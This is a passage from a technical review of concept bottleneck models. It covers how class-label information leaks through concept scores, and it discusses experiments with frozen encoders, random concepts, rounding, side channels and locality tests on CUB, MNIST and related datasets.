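
The species or object labels could not change the concept scores in these heads, because only the label predictor learned from them. Captions could still affect the scores, because an image-text model had produced the concept targets. A head on DINOv2 therefore learned to reproduce the output of a caption-trained network, regardless of what DINOv2 had learned from. To keep both labels and captions from influencing the scores, a developer would need concept annotations from another source.

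These accuracies do not measure leakage, and Tapli and colleagues call for further work on whether their models "inadvertently encode label information outside the declared concept set".

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses DINOv2 to evaluate concepts instead. The concepts come from an image classifier and are found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites features as a combination of a few active components. DINOv2 then helps check whether each concept responds to similar things in different pictures. For every picture, the method averages DINOv2's features over the pixels that activate the concept. The concept scores well if these averages are more alike across pictures than they would be for a random concept.

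DINOv2 provides an outside check on a concept's consistency without human annotations, but this check would not detect label leakage. If a "red wing" concept had turned into a detector for species A, it would respond to the same sort of bird every time and would still get a high consistency score.

None of these studies measures label leakage across encoders with different training histories. A fair comparison would train one architecture on the same photographs in four ways: with species labels, with broader labels, with captions, and with no labels or text. Each encoder would then get the same concept head, fitted to annotations that people made separately for each photograph. CTL would measure how much each version leaks, and covering parts of the bird would test whether the concept scores respond to those parts. Without such a comparison, the case for a self-supervised encoder rests only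 on its having been trained without labels or text.

### Building the concepts in during pretraining

All of these heads use the encoder's features without changing them. If the encoder represents a concept poorly, the head has to rely on whatever correlates with it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead pretrain the model on concepts. They argue that this shapes the features from the start, whereas later fine-tuning can only rearrange features that already exist.

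Their model, Steerling-8B, is a language model with eight billion parameters from Guide Labs. It learns to fill in hidden words in a text, so the word plays the part that the species plays in a bird classifier. Madsen and colleagues first built an annotation system that marks passages with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "gradient descent" or "sarcasm". They then placed a concept module between the main network and the layer that predicts the word. It divides the network's internal vector h into three parts:

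h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum of vectors for the named concepts, each weighted by its score. The second, u, is the same kind of sum over a larger set of unnamed concepts. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, each part's contribution to a predicted word can be calculated exactly.

The three parts always add up to h, so the division alone does not force the model to use the concepts. Training therefore randomly drops elements of the residual, which makes the model rely more on the other two parts. This also lets the word-prediction loss change the concept scores, as the label loss does in joint training. Madsen and colleagues recognise the danger and give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its calculated contribution is exact, but the name "sports" describes it incompletely.

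Their main countermeasure is teacher forcing. During training, they replace the model's predicted concepts with the annotated ones, at every step at first and then less often so that the model learns to work with its own predictions. When the concepts are replaced, the word-prediction loss has no predicted score in k to adjust, so the route for leakage is closed at first and partly open later. In a bird model, independent training keeps it closed throughout.

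Another term in the loss discourages overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. Because this term updates only the unnamed part, it cannot remove extra information from the named scores, though it can stop the unnamed part from repeating what the named part contains.

Madsen and colleagues report that all four of their interpretability measures improve as models grow, but none of the four tests for leakage directly. One checks whether the model predicts the annotated concepts, and another whether the named and unnamed parts are statistically independent. A third asks a language model whether the words most strongly linked to a concept fit its name. The fourth is the share of a prediction that comes from concepts:

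(|k| + |u|) / (|k| + |u| + |ε|)

Each symbol stands for that part's contribution to the predicted word. The measure counts unnamed concepts as well as the named ones a person can read. If named concepts contributed 1, unnamed concepts 8 and the remaining part 1, the measure would be 90%, although named concepts supplied only a tenth of the total.

The scaling experiments compare models that have the concept module from the start with models that never have it. The models with the module predict slightly worse, by a roughly constant amount, which supports the claim that concepts can be built in during pretraining. But the experiments do not include a concept head added to a frozen language model, so they do not show whether scores from the built-in module leak less than those of a head on fixed features.

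## How can the head still recover the label from a frozen encoder?

Freezing the encoder and the concept layer stops the labels from changing the concept scores. But the label predictor still learns from the labels, and it can use any information in the scores that helps predict them. A soft score contains more information than whether its concept is present, and a long enough list of soft scores can contain all the information in the encoder's features, whatever the concepts are named.

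### Odd and even digits from two irrelevant concepts

Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They left out every 4 and every 5 and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. A small network learned the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were absent from every picture. They then froze that network and trained a second one to predict from its two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The true concept values are the same for every picture, so predictions based on them alone would be right 50% of the time, but the second network was right 69% of the time.

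Their explanation is geometric. For a linear concept layer with weights v and offset b, the score is σ(v·h + b), where h is the picture's feature vector. Undoing the squashing function gives

logit(s) = v·h + b = |v| × (signed distance from the boundary)

The boundary is the set of points where the score is exactly 0.5. A rounded score only shows the label predictor which side of the boundary a picture is on, while a soft score also gives its distance from the boundary, which is the picture's position along one direction in feature space. Pictures with scores of 0.01 and 0.001 both count as "absent", but they lie at different distances from the boundary. If odd and even digits tend to lie at different positions along that direction, the soft score helps the label predictor distinguish them.

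To check this, Mahinpei and colleagues found the direction in which the pictures vary most, known as the first principal component. The outputs for "is a 4" and "is a 5" correlated with the pictures' positions along it at −0.72 and −0.67. That position alone correctly predicted whether the digit was odd or even 86% of the time.

The idea of a boundary fits this experiment only loosely. The first network was never trained on a 4 or a 5, so nothing in its training showed where the boundary should be. It would have minimized its loss by giving every picture a score of zero. The second network must have used the scores' small deviations from zero, which had nothing to do with 4s or 5s.

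A second experiment shows how much information about the label can pass through relevant concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues drew points on a plane, assigned each to one of three mutually exclusive concepts, and labeled about 60% of the points positive. They trained the concept network first, then the label predictor.

| The label predictor receives | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept values | 74.5% |
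| Predicted scores, squashed to between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Predicted scores, unsquashed | 95.9% |
| The two original coordinates | 99.3% |

The concept network picked the right concept only 87.0% of the time, yet its scores predicted the label far better than the true values did. When Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the unsquashed scores, the original plane was almost intact, with the points only mildly rearranged. Accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 95.9%, mainly because the concept network changed its input so little, rather than because the concepts nearly explain the label. Squashing the scores lowered accuracy by distorting the plane more strongly, but it did not destroy the information, because the squashing function can be inverted.

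### A shape's position in scores for its size

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* trains an extractor on dSprites, a set of simple white shapes on a black background. The extractor learns to score shape and size from pictures in which the shape is always at the centre. It is then frozen and given pictures with the shape near the top-right or bottom-left edges, and the label is which of the two corners is closer. A predictor trained on the frozen scores can still beat chance, even though the scores should not depend on the shape's position.

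The extractor never had to separate size from position, because the position never changed during training. Someone who checked for leakage only on pictures like the training ones would miss the problem. The same could happen to a bird model whose training photographs all show the bird in the middle of the frame.

The paper measures leakage as how much the scores raise the best possible predictor's average log-likelihood of the label, compared with having no input. If both corners are equally common and the scores always identify the right one, the gain is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The paper is wrong to conclude that zero leakage would mean the scores contain no information about position, because it applies the data-processing inequality in the wrong direction. The scores could reveal how far the shape lies to either side of the line joining the two corners, which does not help to decide which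 corner is closer. Leakage would then be zero for this label, but the scores could still help to predict a different label that depends on the shape's position.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the leakage. Lockhart et al. and Havasi et al. attribute it to using a continuous number for a yes-or-no concept, while *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* attributes it to an extractor that mixes factors. If a "fur" score responded only to fur, its exact value could not reveal an unrelated feature that separates cats from dogs. Both accounts can be right, since a continuous number has room for extra information and an imperfect extractor supplies it. The first account leads to rounding the score to remove that room, and the second to training the extractor to leave the extra information out.

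### Rounding the scores

Rounding works with any frozen encoder and doesn't require retraining the concept layer. On Lockhart and colleagues' four clouds, it reduced the label predictor's accuracy to chance. However, those clouds had only one concept, and rounding works less well as the number of concepts grows.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with meaningless concepts. They used 500 pictures each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and defined each concept by a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values. A picture had the concept if it lay on one particular side. They then predicted whether the digit was even, either from the yes-or-no concept values or from the soft scores of a concept network trained beforehand.

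| Random concepts | Yes-or-no values | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and a similar network working directly from the pixels reached 99%. Each yes-or-no value rules out the pictures on one side of a boundary. A hundred of them confine a picture to a small region, and the digits in that region may be mostly even or mostly odd. Rounding limits what each score can reveal, but the scores together can still reveal the label. Hard values can even identify a species exactly if the annotations they come from do.

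Mahinpei and colleagues would still keep the soft scores, because comparing them with hard scores can help find faults. If the soft scores predict the label much better, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task, or an expert may need to split them into more specific concepts.

### Hard concepts predicted in sequence

Havasi and colleagues wanted to keep hard concepts while losing less accuracy. They give two reasons why hard models are less accurate than soft ones. The concept list may lack a concept that the label depends on, and most models predict each concept separately, so they cannot represent which concepts tend to occur together.

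Suppose a photograph is too dark to show whether a wing is red or black, and each has a probability of 0.5. A model that treats the two concepts separately gives a probability of 0.25 to a wing that is entirely red and entirely black, and another 0.25 to a wing that is neither. Havasi and colleagues use an autoregressive predictor, which decides the concepts one after another and takes the earlier decisions into account:

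p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · p(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂) · …

If the model has set "red wing" to one, it can lower the probability of "black wing" to almost zero. The model draws many complete lists of zeros and ones, predicts the label from each, and averages the predictions. The average still depends on the decimals of the concept probabilities, but the label predictor learned from true concept values, so it could not learn a code hidden in those decimals.

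Havasi and colleagues report that this predictor improved concept accuracy and the response to interventions, compared with soft models and ordinary hard ones. It learns from concept annotations alone, so a developer could fit it to the features of a frozen encoder. But its prediction of a later concept can come from earlier concepts instead of the picture. The model may predict a curved beak because it has already predicted a red wing, and a reader who treats the two as separate observations will count the same evidence twice.

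### A side channel for what the concepts leave out

For a missing concept, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a short list z of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model also predicts from the picture. The label predictor receives both lists. Training maximises

log p(c | x) + log E[p(y | c, z)]

where E averages over the values of z that the model considers likely for the picture. The label predictor receives the true named concepts during training, so the label loss never passes through their scores. It has less reason to hide information in those scores anyway, because the side channel offers an easier way through. Mahinpei and colleagues' free score, which the second section described, was meant to have the same effect, but it sat beside soft scores that could still leak.

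The side channel has to learn from the labels because nobody has annotated it. In Havasi and colleagues' formulation, it shares its parameters with the concept predictor, so the label loss can change the network that produces the named concepts. A developer who wants to keep the encoder frozen would have to give the side channel its own layer on top of the fixed features and train only that layer on the labels.

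To find out how much is missing from the named concepts, Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain. In Mahinpei and colleagues' synthetic task with the sign of z missing, the signs of x and y determine the label half the time, so they provide 0.5 of the label's 1 bit, and C is 0.5.

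The score is less reliable for measuring how much the model uses its side channel, which Havasi and colleagues also intend it to do. Eight unnamed concepts have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own. With CUB's majority-vote annotations, the named concepts also determine the species, so the completeness score C is 1. A model could therefore predict the species entirely from the side channel and still have a perfect score.

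They report that the side channel made hard models more accurate without affecting concept predictions or interventions. The drawback is that the named concepts don't explain the whole prediction. When a user needs a complete explanation, the model can average over the side channel and predict from the named concepts alone.

### Training the scores to leave information out

An older idea is to make the concept scores uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with concept whitening, which decorrelates and rotates the network's representation so that each concept lines up with one axis. They used the digits 1 to 6, with the label "less than 4", and aligned the axes with "is a 1" and "is a 2". The rotated representation passed all the purity tests proposed for the method, yet any axis could still predict any of the concepts 1, 2 and 3.

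They give two reasons. The first is that the purity tests summarise each concept by one number, while the label predictor receives a larger representation. The second is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If one score is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and another is its square, their correlation is zero, although the first determines the second. Concept whitening also trains the encoder on the task, so the encoder is not frozen.

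*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a more direct penalty. A concept loss rewards a score for containing its concept, but does not punish it for containing anything else. The paper therefore adds a term that tries to predict each score from the true concept value alone and penalises whatever it cannot predict. For yes-or-no concepts, the total loss amounts to

L_Y + β Σⱼ L_C + γ Σⱼ ½(sⱼ − tⱼ)²

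where the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and β and γ set the weights. The scores here are unsquashed. During training, the model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score.

In the two-species code, the drop from 0.95 to 0.75 corresponds to a drop in the logit from 2.94 to 1.10. With γ = 1, this raises the penalty by about 1.8 nats, far more than the 0.69 nats by which the code could reduce the label loss.

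Without noise, training could get around the penalty by narrowing the gap between the two unsquashed scores and increasing the label predictor's weights. The noise prevents this because larger weights amplify it as much as the gap. With a gap of 0.2, a label predictor that compares the two scores picks the right species only about 56% of the time. A probe that reads the scores before the noise is added could still find the gap, so the penalty must also keep it small.

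The paper reports more interpretable representations and better interventions than earlier designs achieved. Its full loss includes the label loss and trains the encoder, so the published method lacks the guarantee that freezing provides. But the penalty does not need the labels, so a developer could combine it with the concept loss to train a concept layer on a frozen encoder. On Lockhart and colleagues' four clouds, the penalty would push both "absent" clouds towards −3 and both "present" clouds towards 3, which would remove the differences in height that revealed the label. The concept layer would have to be flexible enough to map different heights to the same score.

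The penalty in f-CBM is narrower because it applies only to extra information about the label. Information that does not help predict the current label can therefore stay in the scores, where a label predictor for another task might use it. Like CTL, the penalty can miss information encoded across several scores. f-CBM does not freeze the encoder either.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* cites GlanceNets as another design for handling pictures unlike the training ones. GlanceNets train an encoder to keep each concept separate from everything else, and include a check for inputs with unfamiliar concepts. In the dSprites example, such a check could flag a shape near the edge of the picture before anyone relied on its scores.

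### Enough linear scores return the features

If each soft score gives a picture's position along one direction, enough scores together give its position in every direction. The label predictor can then use the encoder's features as if there were no concepts in between.

Let the encoder produce d features, and let a linear concept layer compute K scores from them:

s = W_c h

Each row of the matrix W_c belongs to one concept. Suppose W_c has full column rank, which means that none of its d columns can be written as a combination of the others. This requires at least as many concepts as features. There is then a matrix that undoes the concept layer:

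W_c⁺ = (W_cᵀ W_c)⁻¹ W_cᵀ, with W_c⁺ W_c = I

Now take any linear classifier on the features, with weights W. If the label predictor has the weights W_f = W W_c⁺, it gives exactly the same output:

W_f s = W W_c⁺ W_c h = W h

This calculation does not use the names of the concepts. It also does not require the labels to reach the concept layer, so the result holds under the full freezing procedure.

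Two features are enough to see how it works. Call them z₁ and z₂, and suppose that z₁ reflects the bird's size. The concept layer computes

"red wing" = z₁ + z₂

"curved beak" = z₁ − z₂

If the label predictor gives each score a weight of 0.5, it gets

0.5 (z₁ + z₂) + 0.5 (z₁ − z₂) = z₁

Weights of 0.5 and −0.5 would return z₂. A bird with features (0.8, 0.2) has scores of 1.0 for "red wing" and 0.6 for "curved beak", and a bird with features (0.8, −0.2) has the reverse. The wing is most prominent in the first bird's explanation and the beak in the second's, but both predictions are 0.8 and depend only on size.

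Full column rank is sufficient but often unnecessary, because a label predictor only has to recover the directions that separate the classes. For two species, one direction is enough. Linearity alone is not sufficient. For example, if the model had only the "red wing" score, z₁ + z₂, no weight could recover z₁ from it.

The scores can also be so similar that recovery needs extreme weights. From the scores z₁ and z₁ + 0.01z₂, the label predictor can get z₂ only by multiplying their difference by 100, which also multiplies any error by 100. Squashing the scores prevents an exact linear recovery, but many designs give the label predictor unsquashed scores or similarities.

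### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem and find it in several influential designs, including label-free concept bottleneck models. To test it, they kept the usual architecture and replaced the concepts with nonsense. One set was 2,500 random strings such as "psybxtfoxqxlw". Another contained words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes" and "fifth". As with ordinary concepts, a linear concept layer learned to reproduce an image-text model's similarities, here from ResNet-50 features.

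With either set, the models classified more than 85% of the ImageNet100 pictures correctly. Guessing would get 1% right, and a linear classifier on the raw features gets 91.3%. In repeated runs on ImageNet100 and the scene dataset Places365, replacing relevant concepts with random strings made almost no difference to a linear model.

The rank of the concept layer may explain part of the remaining gap to 91.3%. The layer can in principle have full column rank, because there are more strings than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. But the image-text model computes every similarity from its own features. If it has fewer than 2,048, a concept layer that reproduces the similarities well cannot have full column rank.

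Tapli and colleagues also propose a check developers can run before training. For each picture, they keep the 100 most similar concepts, turn their similarities into probabilities, and compute the entropy. The entropy is low if a few concepts clearly stand out, and its maximum is ln 100, or about 4.61.

| Concept set | ImageNet100 | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 4.31 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 |
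| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 |

The measure ranks the three sets correctly on both datasets, but on CUB the annotated bird attributes score only slightly better than the Roman law terms. A low entropy is no evidence against leakage, because the measure only shows whether the words suit the pictures. A "red wing" score could still contain information besides the colour of the wing.

### How many random concepts are enough?

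*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) estimates how many random concepts are enough to keep the classes linearly separable. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using the encoder's d features, a flat list of random concepts preserves that separation with high probability once the number of concepts is of order d. The rank argument makes this more exact, because d directions drawn at random almost surely give full column rank, so d concepts are enough.

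Far fewer concepts can be enough in practice. Wang and Paschke used a frozen CLIP encoder with 512 features and built each concept from one to five random dictionary words, such as "river bright stone". The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and a linear classifier on the features gives about 94.6%. The last column is for their own design, which divides the concepts among the four decision points of a tree.

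| Random phrases in total | Flat list | Tree with four decision points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| 32 | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

With the flat list, 64 phrases, an eighth of the number of features, were enough to come within five points of the linear classifier's accuracy. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the label predictor needs few directions. A developer therefore cannot assume that a list is safe because it is shorter than the feature vector. Training the same model on random phrases is more informative than comparing lengths, because it shows how much accuracy the meaningful phrases add.

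### A non-linear concept layer

Tapli and colleagues keep the encoder frozen and break the linear chain with their two-layer concept network, which has a ReLU between its layers. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

With relevant concepts and the same ResNet-50, this model reached 85.5% on ImageNet100. With random strings as concepts, its accuracy fell by roughly 25 points and varied more between runs. The model now depends somewhat on its concepts, but about 60% is still very high for a hundred classes and meaningless concepts.

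Tapli and colleagues write that the ReLU ensures the model cannot bypass the concepts. It does rule out simply multiplying the two matrices together, but a layer with a ReLU can still compute a linear function, because

max(0, a) − max(0, −a) = a

for any number a. The training targets also encourage this kind of bypass. A string's similarity to a picture is a linear function of the image-text model's features, once these are scaled to a common length. A concept layer that reproduced 2,500 similarities perfectly would therefore give the label predictor a linear view of those features. The 25-point drop probably owes something to errors in reproducing the similarities, in which case a better concept layer would leak more.

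### Fewer concepts per decision

Another way to limit linear recovery is to let each class use only a few scores. Developers usually do this with a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the label predictor's weights to zero without changing the encoder. Wang and Paschke applied such a penalty to a flat list of 60 random phrases on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 84.5% with the weakest penalty they tried, 70.0% with a medium one and about 39% with the strongest.

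A sparse label predictor cannot combine hundreds of scores to rebuild a feature. But it keeps the scores that best predict the label, and a score that leaks the label predicts it very well. Sparsity therefore does not prevent leakage through the soft scores in the parity experiment, where two scores were enough to recover the label.

Wang and Paschke's own design builds the restriction into the architecture. They average CLIP's features for each class and group similar classes into a tree, so a picture might first go to "animal" or "vehicle" and then to a narrower group. Each decision point has its own short list of concepts. The model computes the picture's similarity to each concept on the list and turns a weighted sum of these similarities into probabilities for the branches. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned factor for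 that class.

According to their proposition, a tree with m decision points needs on the order of d random concepts at each one, so m times as many in total as a flat list. Their experiments support this comparison. When every decision point had as many phrases as the whole flat list, the tree was about as accurate as the flat model. With the total fixed at 60 phrases, accuracy fell from 88.4% with one decision point to 54.1% with nine.

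They also compared random phrases with the same total number of meaningful concepts. The flat model with meaningful concepts is LaBo, an earlier design that uses concepts written by a language model. UCF101 consists of stills from videos of human actions.

| Dataset | Flat, random | Flat, meaningful | Tree, random | Tree, meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
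| UCF101 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
| CUB | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 72.8% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 72.9% |

On ImageNet, the flat models had 1,000 concepts for 512 features. Random phrases did as well as meaningful ones in these models, and both matched the linear classifier's 73.0% accuracy. The tree used an average of 339 concepts per class instead of 868, without losing accuracy. Whether the phrases were meaningful mattered more in the tree, but random ones still reached 69.6%, only about three points less than meaningful ones.

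The tree keeps CLIP frozen, and the label loss trains only the weights, the sharpness of each decision and the factor for each class. The similarity between a picture and a given phrase therefore passes the shuffled-label test. The labels still influence the explanation through the class averages from which the tree grows and through the choice of concepts, since the method selects those whose similarities best predict the class. This selection can favour a concept because its score leaks information about the class.

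The comparison with random phrases also does not test whether a meaningful concept's score measures the feature it is named after. In one of Wang and Paschke's examples, the tree correctly classifies a photograph of a belted kingfisher but lists "orange streaks", which are not in the photograph. In another, it correctly classifies an image as bowling, but one of the three strongest concepts in the final decision is "colored cue ball markings", which belongs to billiards.

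## Can the concept annotations bring the label back in?

Freezing the encoder and training the concept layer on concept annotations alone prevents the label loss from affecting the concept scores, but this does not help if the annotations depend on the label. On CUB they usually do, because later studies have mostly kept Koh and colleagues' majority vote within each species. A concept layer can learn the species from such targets without receiving a species label.

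### One list of attributes per species

A photograph's concept targets depend only on its species, apart from the single vote the photograph contributes to them. The targets therefore form a table with 200 rows, one per species, and 112 columns, one per concept. No two rows are the same, so a complete list of targets identifies the species.

A model that recognises the species can look up its row and get every concept right without using the wing or the beak. It can also do well with some mistakes. Suppose it names the right species for 72% of the photographs, and the species it wrongly names share 85% of their attributes with the right ones. Its concept accuracy is then

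0.72 × 100% + 0.28 × 85% = 95.8%

Rounding the scores does not help here, because the information about the species is in the pattern of zeros and ones, not in the decimals. Without using a trained label predictor, Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of two models, compared them with each species' row, and chose the row that differed in the fewest places. For a concept embedding model trained with the label loss, the nearest row differed in 3.9 of the 112 places on average and belonged to the right species for 70.5% of the photographs. A model trained on concepts alone, with features that each cover a small patch of the picture, still reached 45%.

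The table also makes interventions look more effective than they are. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that correcting every concept reduces label error to 0% on CUB but leaves it at around 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images. On CUB, the correct values are those in the species' row of the table, so entering all of them amounts to entering the species.

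The same study gives an example of birds that differ from their row. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. The model tends to classify these few correctly only if it scores their underparts as black. A user who corrects the score to match the photograph can therefore cause the model to misclassify a bird it had classified correctly.

Hidden parts cause a similar problem. The targets record a black wing as black even when it is hidden in the photograph, but during interventions researchers often enter zero for hidden parts. In the 2023 study, doing this on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly raised the label error to more than seven times its original value.

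### How far the lists differ from the photographs

Saralajew and colleagues compared these class-level annotations with the workers' original answers and found that the two agree on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the answers the workers were certain of raises agreement to about 84%, but removes almost half the pairs. The workers' uncertainty therefore explains little of the mismatch.

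Hidden parts can account for only about a third of the disagreements. In the other 64 to 65%, the worker marked the concept as present but the vote set it to absent. This happens when a worker makes a mistake or when only a minority of a species' photographs show the attribute, for example because males and females look different.

A model that reproduced the workers' answers exactly would score 82% against the class-level annotations, but standard models score about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that standard models must be predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. This probably explains much of the difference, but the vote also corrects some workers' mistakes, so a model that looked only at the relevant part could score somewhat above 82%.

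Saralajew and colleagues also tested the models trained on class-level annotations against the workers' answers. The concept accuracy of two standard models dropped from about 95% to 81%, which they take as a sign that the two sets of annotations are largely consistent. But a model that recognised every species and looked up its class-level annotations would get 82% on the same test, so the result gives no reason to think that the models examine each attribute.

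The audit's reference figure of 37.5% is the best species accuracy obtained from the workers' answers, and it came from a small neural network. Keeping only the most certain answers lowered the accuracy. The class-level lists would give 100%, so most of the species information in the usual targets comes from the vote and not from what a worker could see in the individual photograph.

### Species information without a label loss

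Saralajew and colleagues then trained models on the class-level annotations without a label loss, and probed the frozen scores for the species. The models differed in how much of the image each feature covers.

| Encoder | Area each feature covers | Concept accuracy | Species from raw scores | Species from rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% | 72.6% |
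| BagNet-33 | 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% | 12.6% |

Predicting species from the ResNet50 scores is almost twice as accurate as predicting it from the workers' answers, although no label loss influenced the scores. The first row also matches the lookup example above, so a species classifier combined with a lookup table could produce the same concept accuracy.

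Restricting the features to 33-pixel patches lowers species accuracy by 29 points, more than the 12 points that the label loss added in the same audit. Part of the drop occurs because the model also becomes worse at recognising real concepts, since a small patch may not contain a whole beak or wing pattern. This missing concept information could offset leaked species information, so BagNet-33's scores may still contain leakage even though its result is close to the 37.5% reference.

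The audit also tested whether concepts leak because they share one set of features. Giving all concepts a shared part instead of separate ones lowered the probe's accuracy from 72.1% to 64.7% with ResNet50, and from 42.8% to 20.6% with BagNet-33. But concept accuracy also fell by 13 points in both cases, so sharing is not a useful remedy. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this drop to their scoring method, under which one feature vector cannot closely match two very different concepts.

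The experiments did not cover every combination of these choices, and all the figures come from CUB. Replacing a ResNet50 with a BagNet also changes more than the patch size. The encoders also learned from the concept annotations, as in sequential training. With an encoder frozen from the start, the concept layer could still learn the table if the features separate the species.

### The head stands in for the tail

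A score that comes from a single 33-pixel patch can be traced to an exact place in the picture. Saralajew and colleagues used this to check whether the patch lies near the part the concept describes. They adapted the test from *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which estimates the region behind each concept score and compares it with annotated bird parts. For ordinary encoders, that estimate needs an attribution method such as Grad-CAM, which only approximates the region.

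The table shows how often the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the correct part, in an image 224 pixels wide. Both models use BagNet-33 and learn from concepts alone.

| Part described by the concept | Class-level annotations | Per-photograph annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level annotations, the model scores body, wing and tail concepts mainly from the head. The head distinguishes bird species well, and every photograph of a species has the same target for "black tail". A patch showing the head can therefore predict that target just as well as a patch showing the tail, and can do so even when the tail is hidden.

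The test covers only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted, so it cannot show where false positives come from. In a stricter version, the patch had to lie closer to its own part than to another part with the same attribute. The model trained on class-level annotations passed 51.9% of the time and the other model passed 56.9%, compared with 50% by chance.

For models without local patches, one can hide a part and check whether the concept score falls. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that each concept describes and, for comparison, an unrelated part and a random area. The table shows the average drop in the concept score for two models trained on class-level annotations.

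| Blurred area | BagNet-33 (scores from −1 to 1) | Concept embedding model (scores from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's own part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

The embedding model's scores hardly changed when the concept's own part was blurred, but its predicted species changed in 19.4% of those cases, and a reader could not tell why from the scores. The BagNet-33 scores did change, but mostly in response to blurring the head. Scores for head concepts dropped by 0.755 when the head was blurred, while scores for other concepts dropped by only 0.135 when their own part was blurred.

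### Other tests of locality

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out parts of the birds and found the same insensitivity. By their definition, a model respects locality if each concept score depends only on the region needed to recognise that concept. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, masking the relevant part changed the score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. For a label-free model, the changes were 0.053 and 0.052. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a masked tail.

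They also give a theoretical reason. Suppose a model already knows some concepts, and s of their possible values are clues to another concept. Each clue is present with a probability of at least β and, when present, right with a probability of at least 1 − α. A predictor that uses only these clues can then achieve an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

The second term is the probability that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With five clues that are each present half the time and right 95% of the time, the error is at most about 8%, and the predictor never has to examine the concept itself. The majority vote makes such clues more reliable by removing the variation within each species.

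Annotations are not the only cause, however. Raman and colleagues trained models on pictures of squares and triangles in which the shape in one place was unrelated to the shapes elsewhere. In a seven-layer network, they could still move a concept score from one end of its range to the other with targeted changes outside the relevant place. Such changes can produce pictures unlike any real one, so this is a harsher test than masking.

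They recommend concept embedding models and ProbCBM, partly because these resist targeted changes better. Their masking results do not support that advice. On CUB, masking the relevant part changed ProbCBM's scores by only 0.008. On the synthetic shapes, the ordinary model's scores changed by 0.500 when the relevant place was masked and by 0.052 when an unrelated one was, which is the desired pattern. The embedding model's scores changed by 0.380 and 0.355, respectively.

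Koh and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. They pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training, then changed the backgrounds for testing, and concept bottleneck models coped better than ordinary classifiers. They explain that several species share each concept, so a concept appears with several backgrounds and no single one predicts it. The same reasoning should discourage a model from using the head to predict tail colour, because species with the same tail colour have different heads. But the localisation results show that, with CUB's usual annotations, sharing concepts across species is not enough to prevent this.

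### Missing findings in the knee x-rays

The knee dataset has a less obvious version of the problem. Radiologists graded every knee for arthritis and recorded joint space narrowing for everyone, but they assessed the other findings, such as bone spurs, only in participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set these findings to zero for everyone else.

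A zero for "bone spurs" can therefore mean that a radiologist found none, or that the participant's grades were never high enough for anyone to record spurs. In the second case, the concept value comes from the label. A model trained on these values may learn to give a low score to any knee that looks low-grade, even if a small spur is visible. This could affect eight of the ten concepts in the model. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades because the filled-in zeros made most knees in those grades impossible to tell apart, but they did not measure how the zeros affect the concept scores.

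### Concepts written from class names

Designs without human annotation often take their concepts from a language model and score them with an image-text model such as CLIP. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) cites a design that uses GPT-3 to describe what each class looks like.

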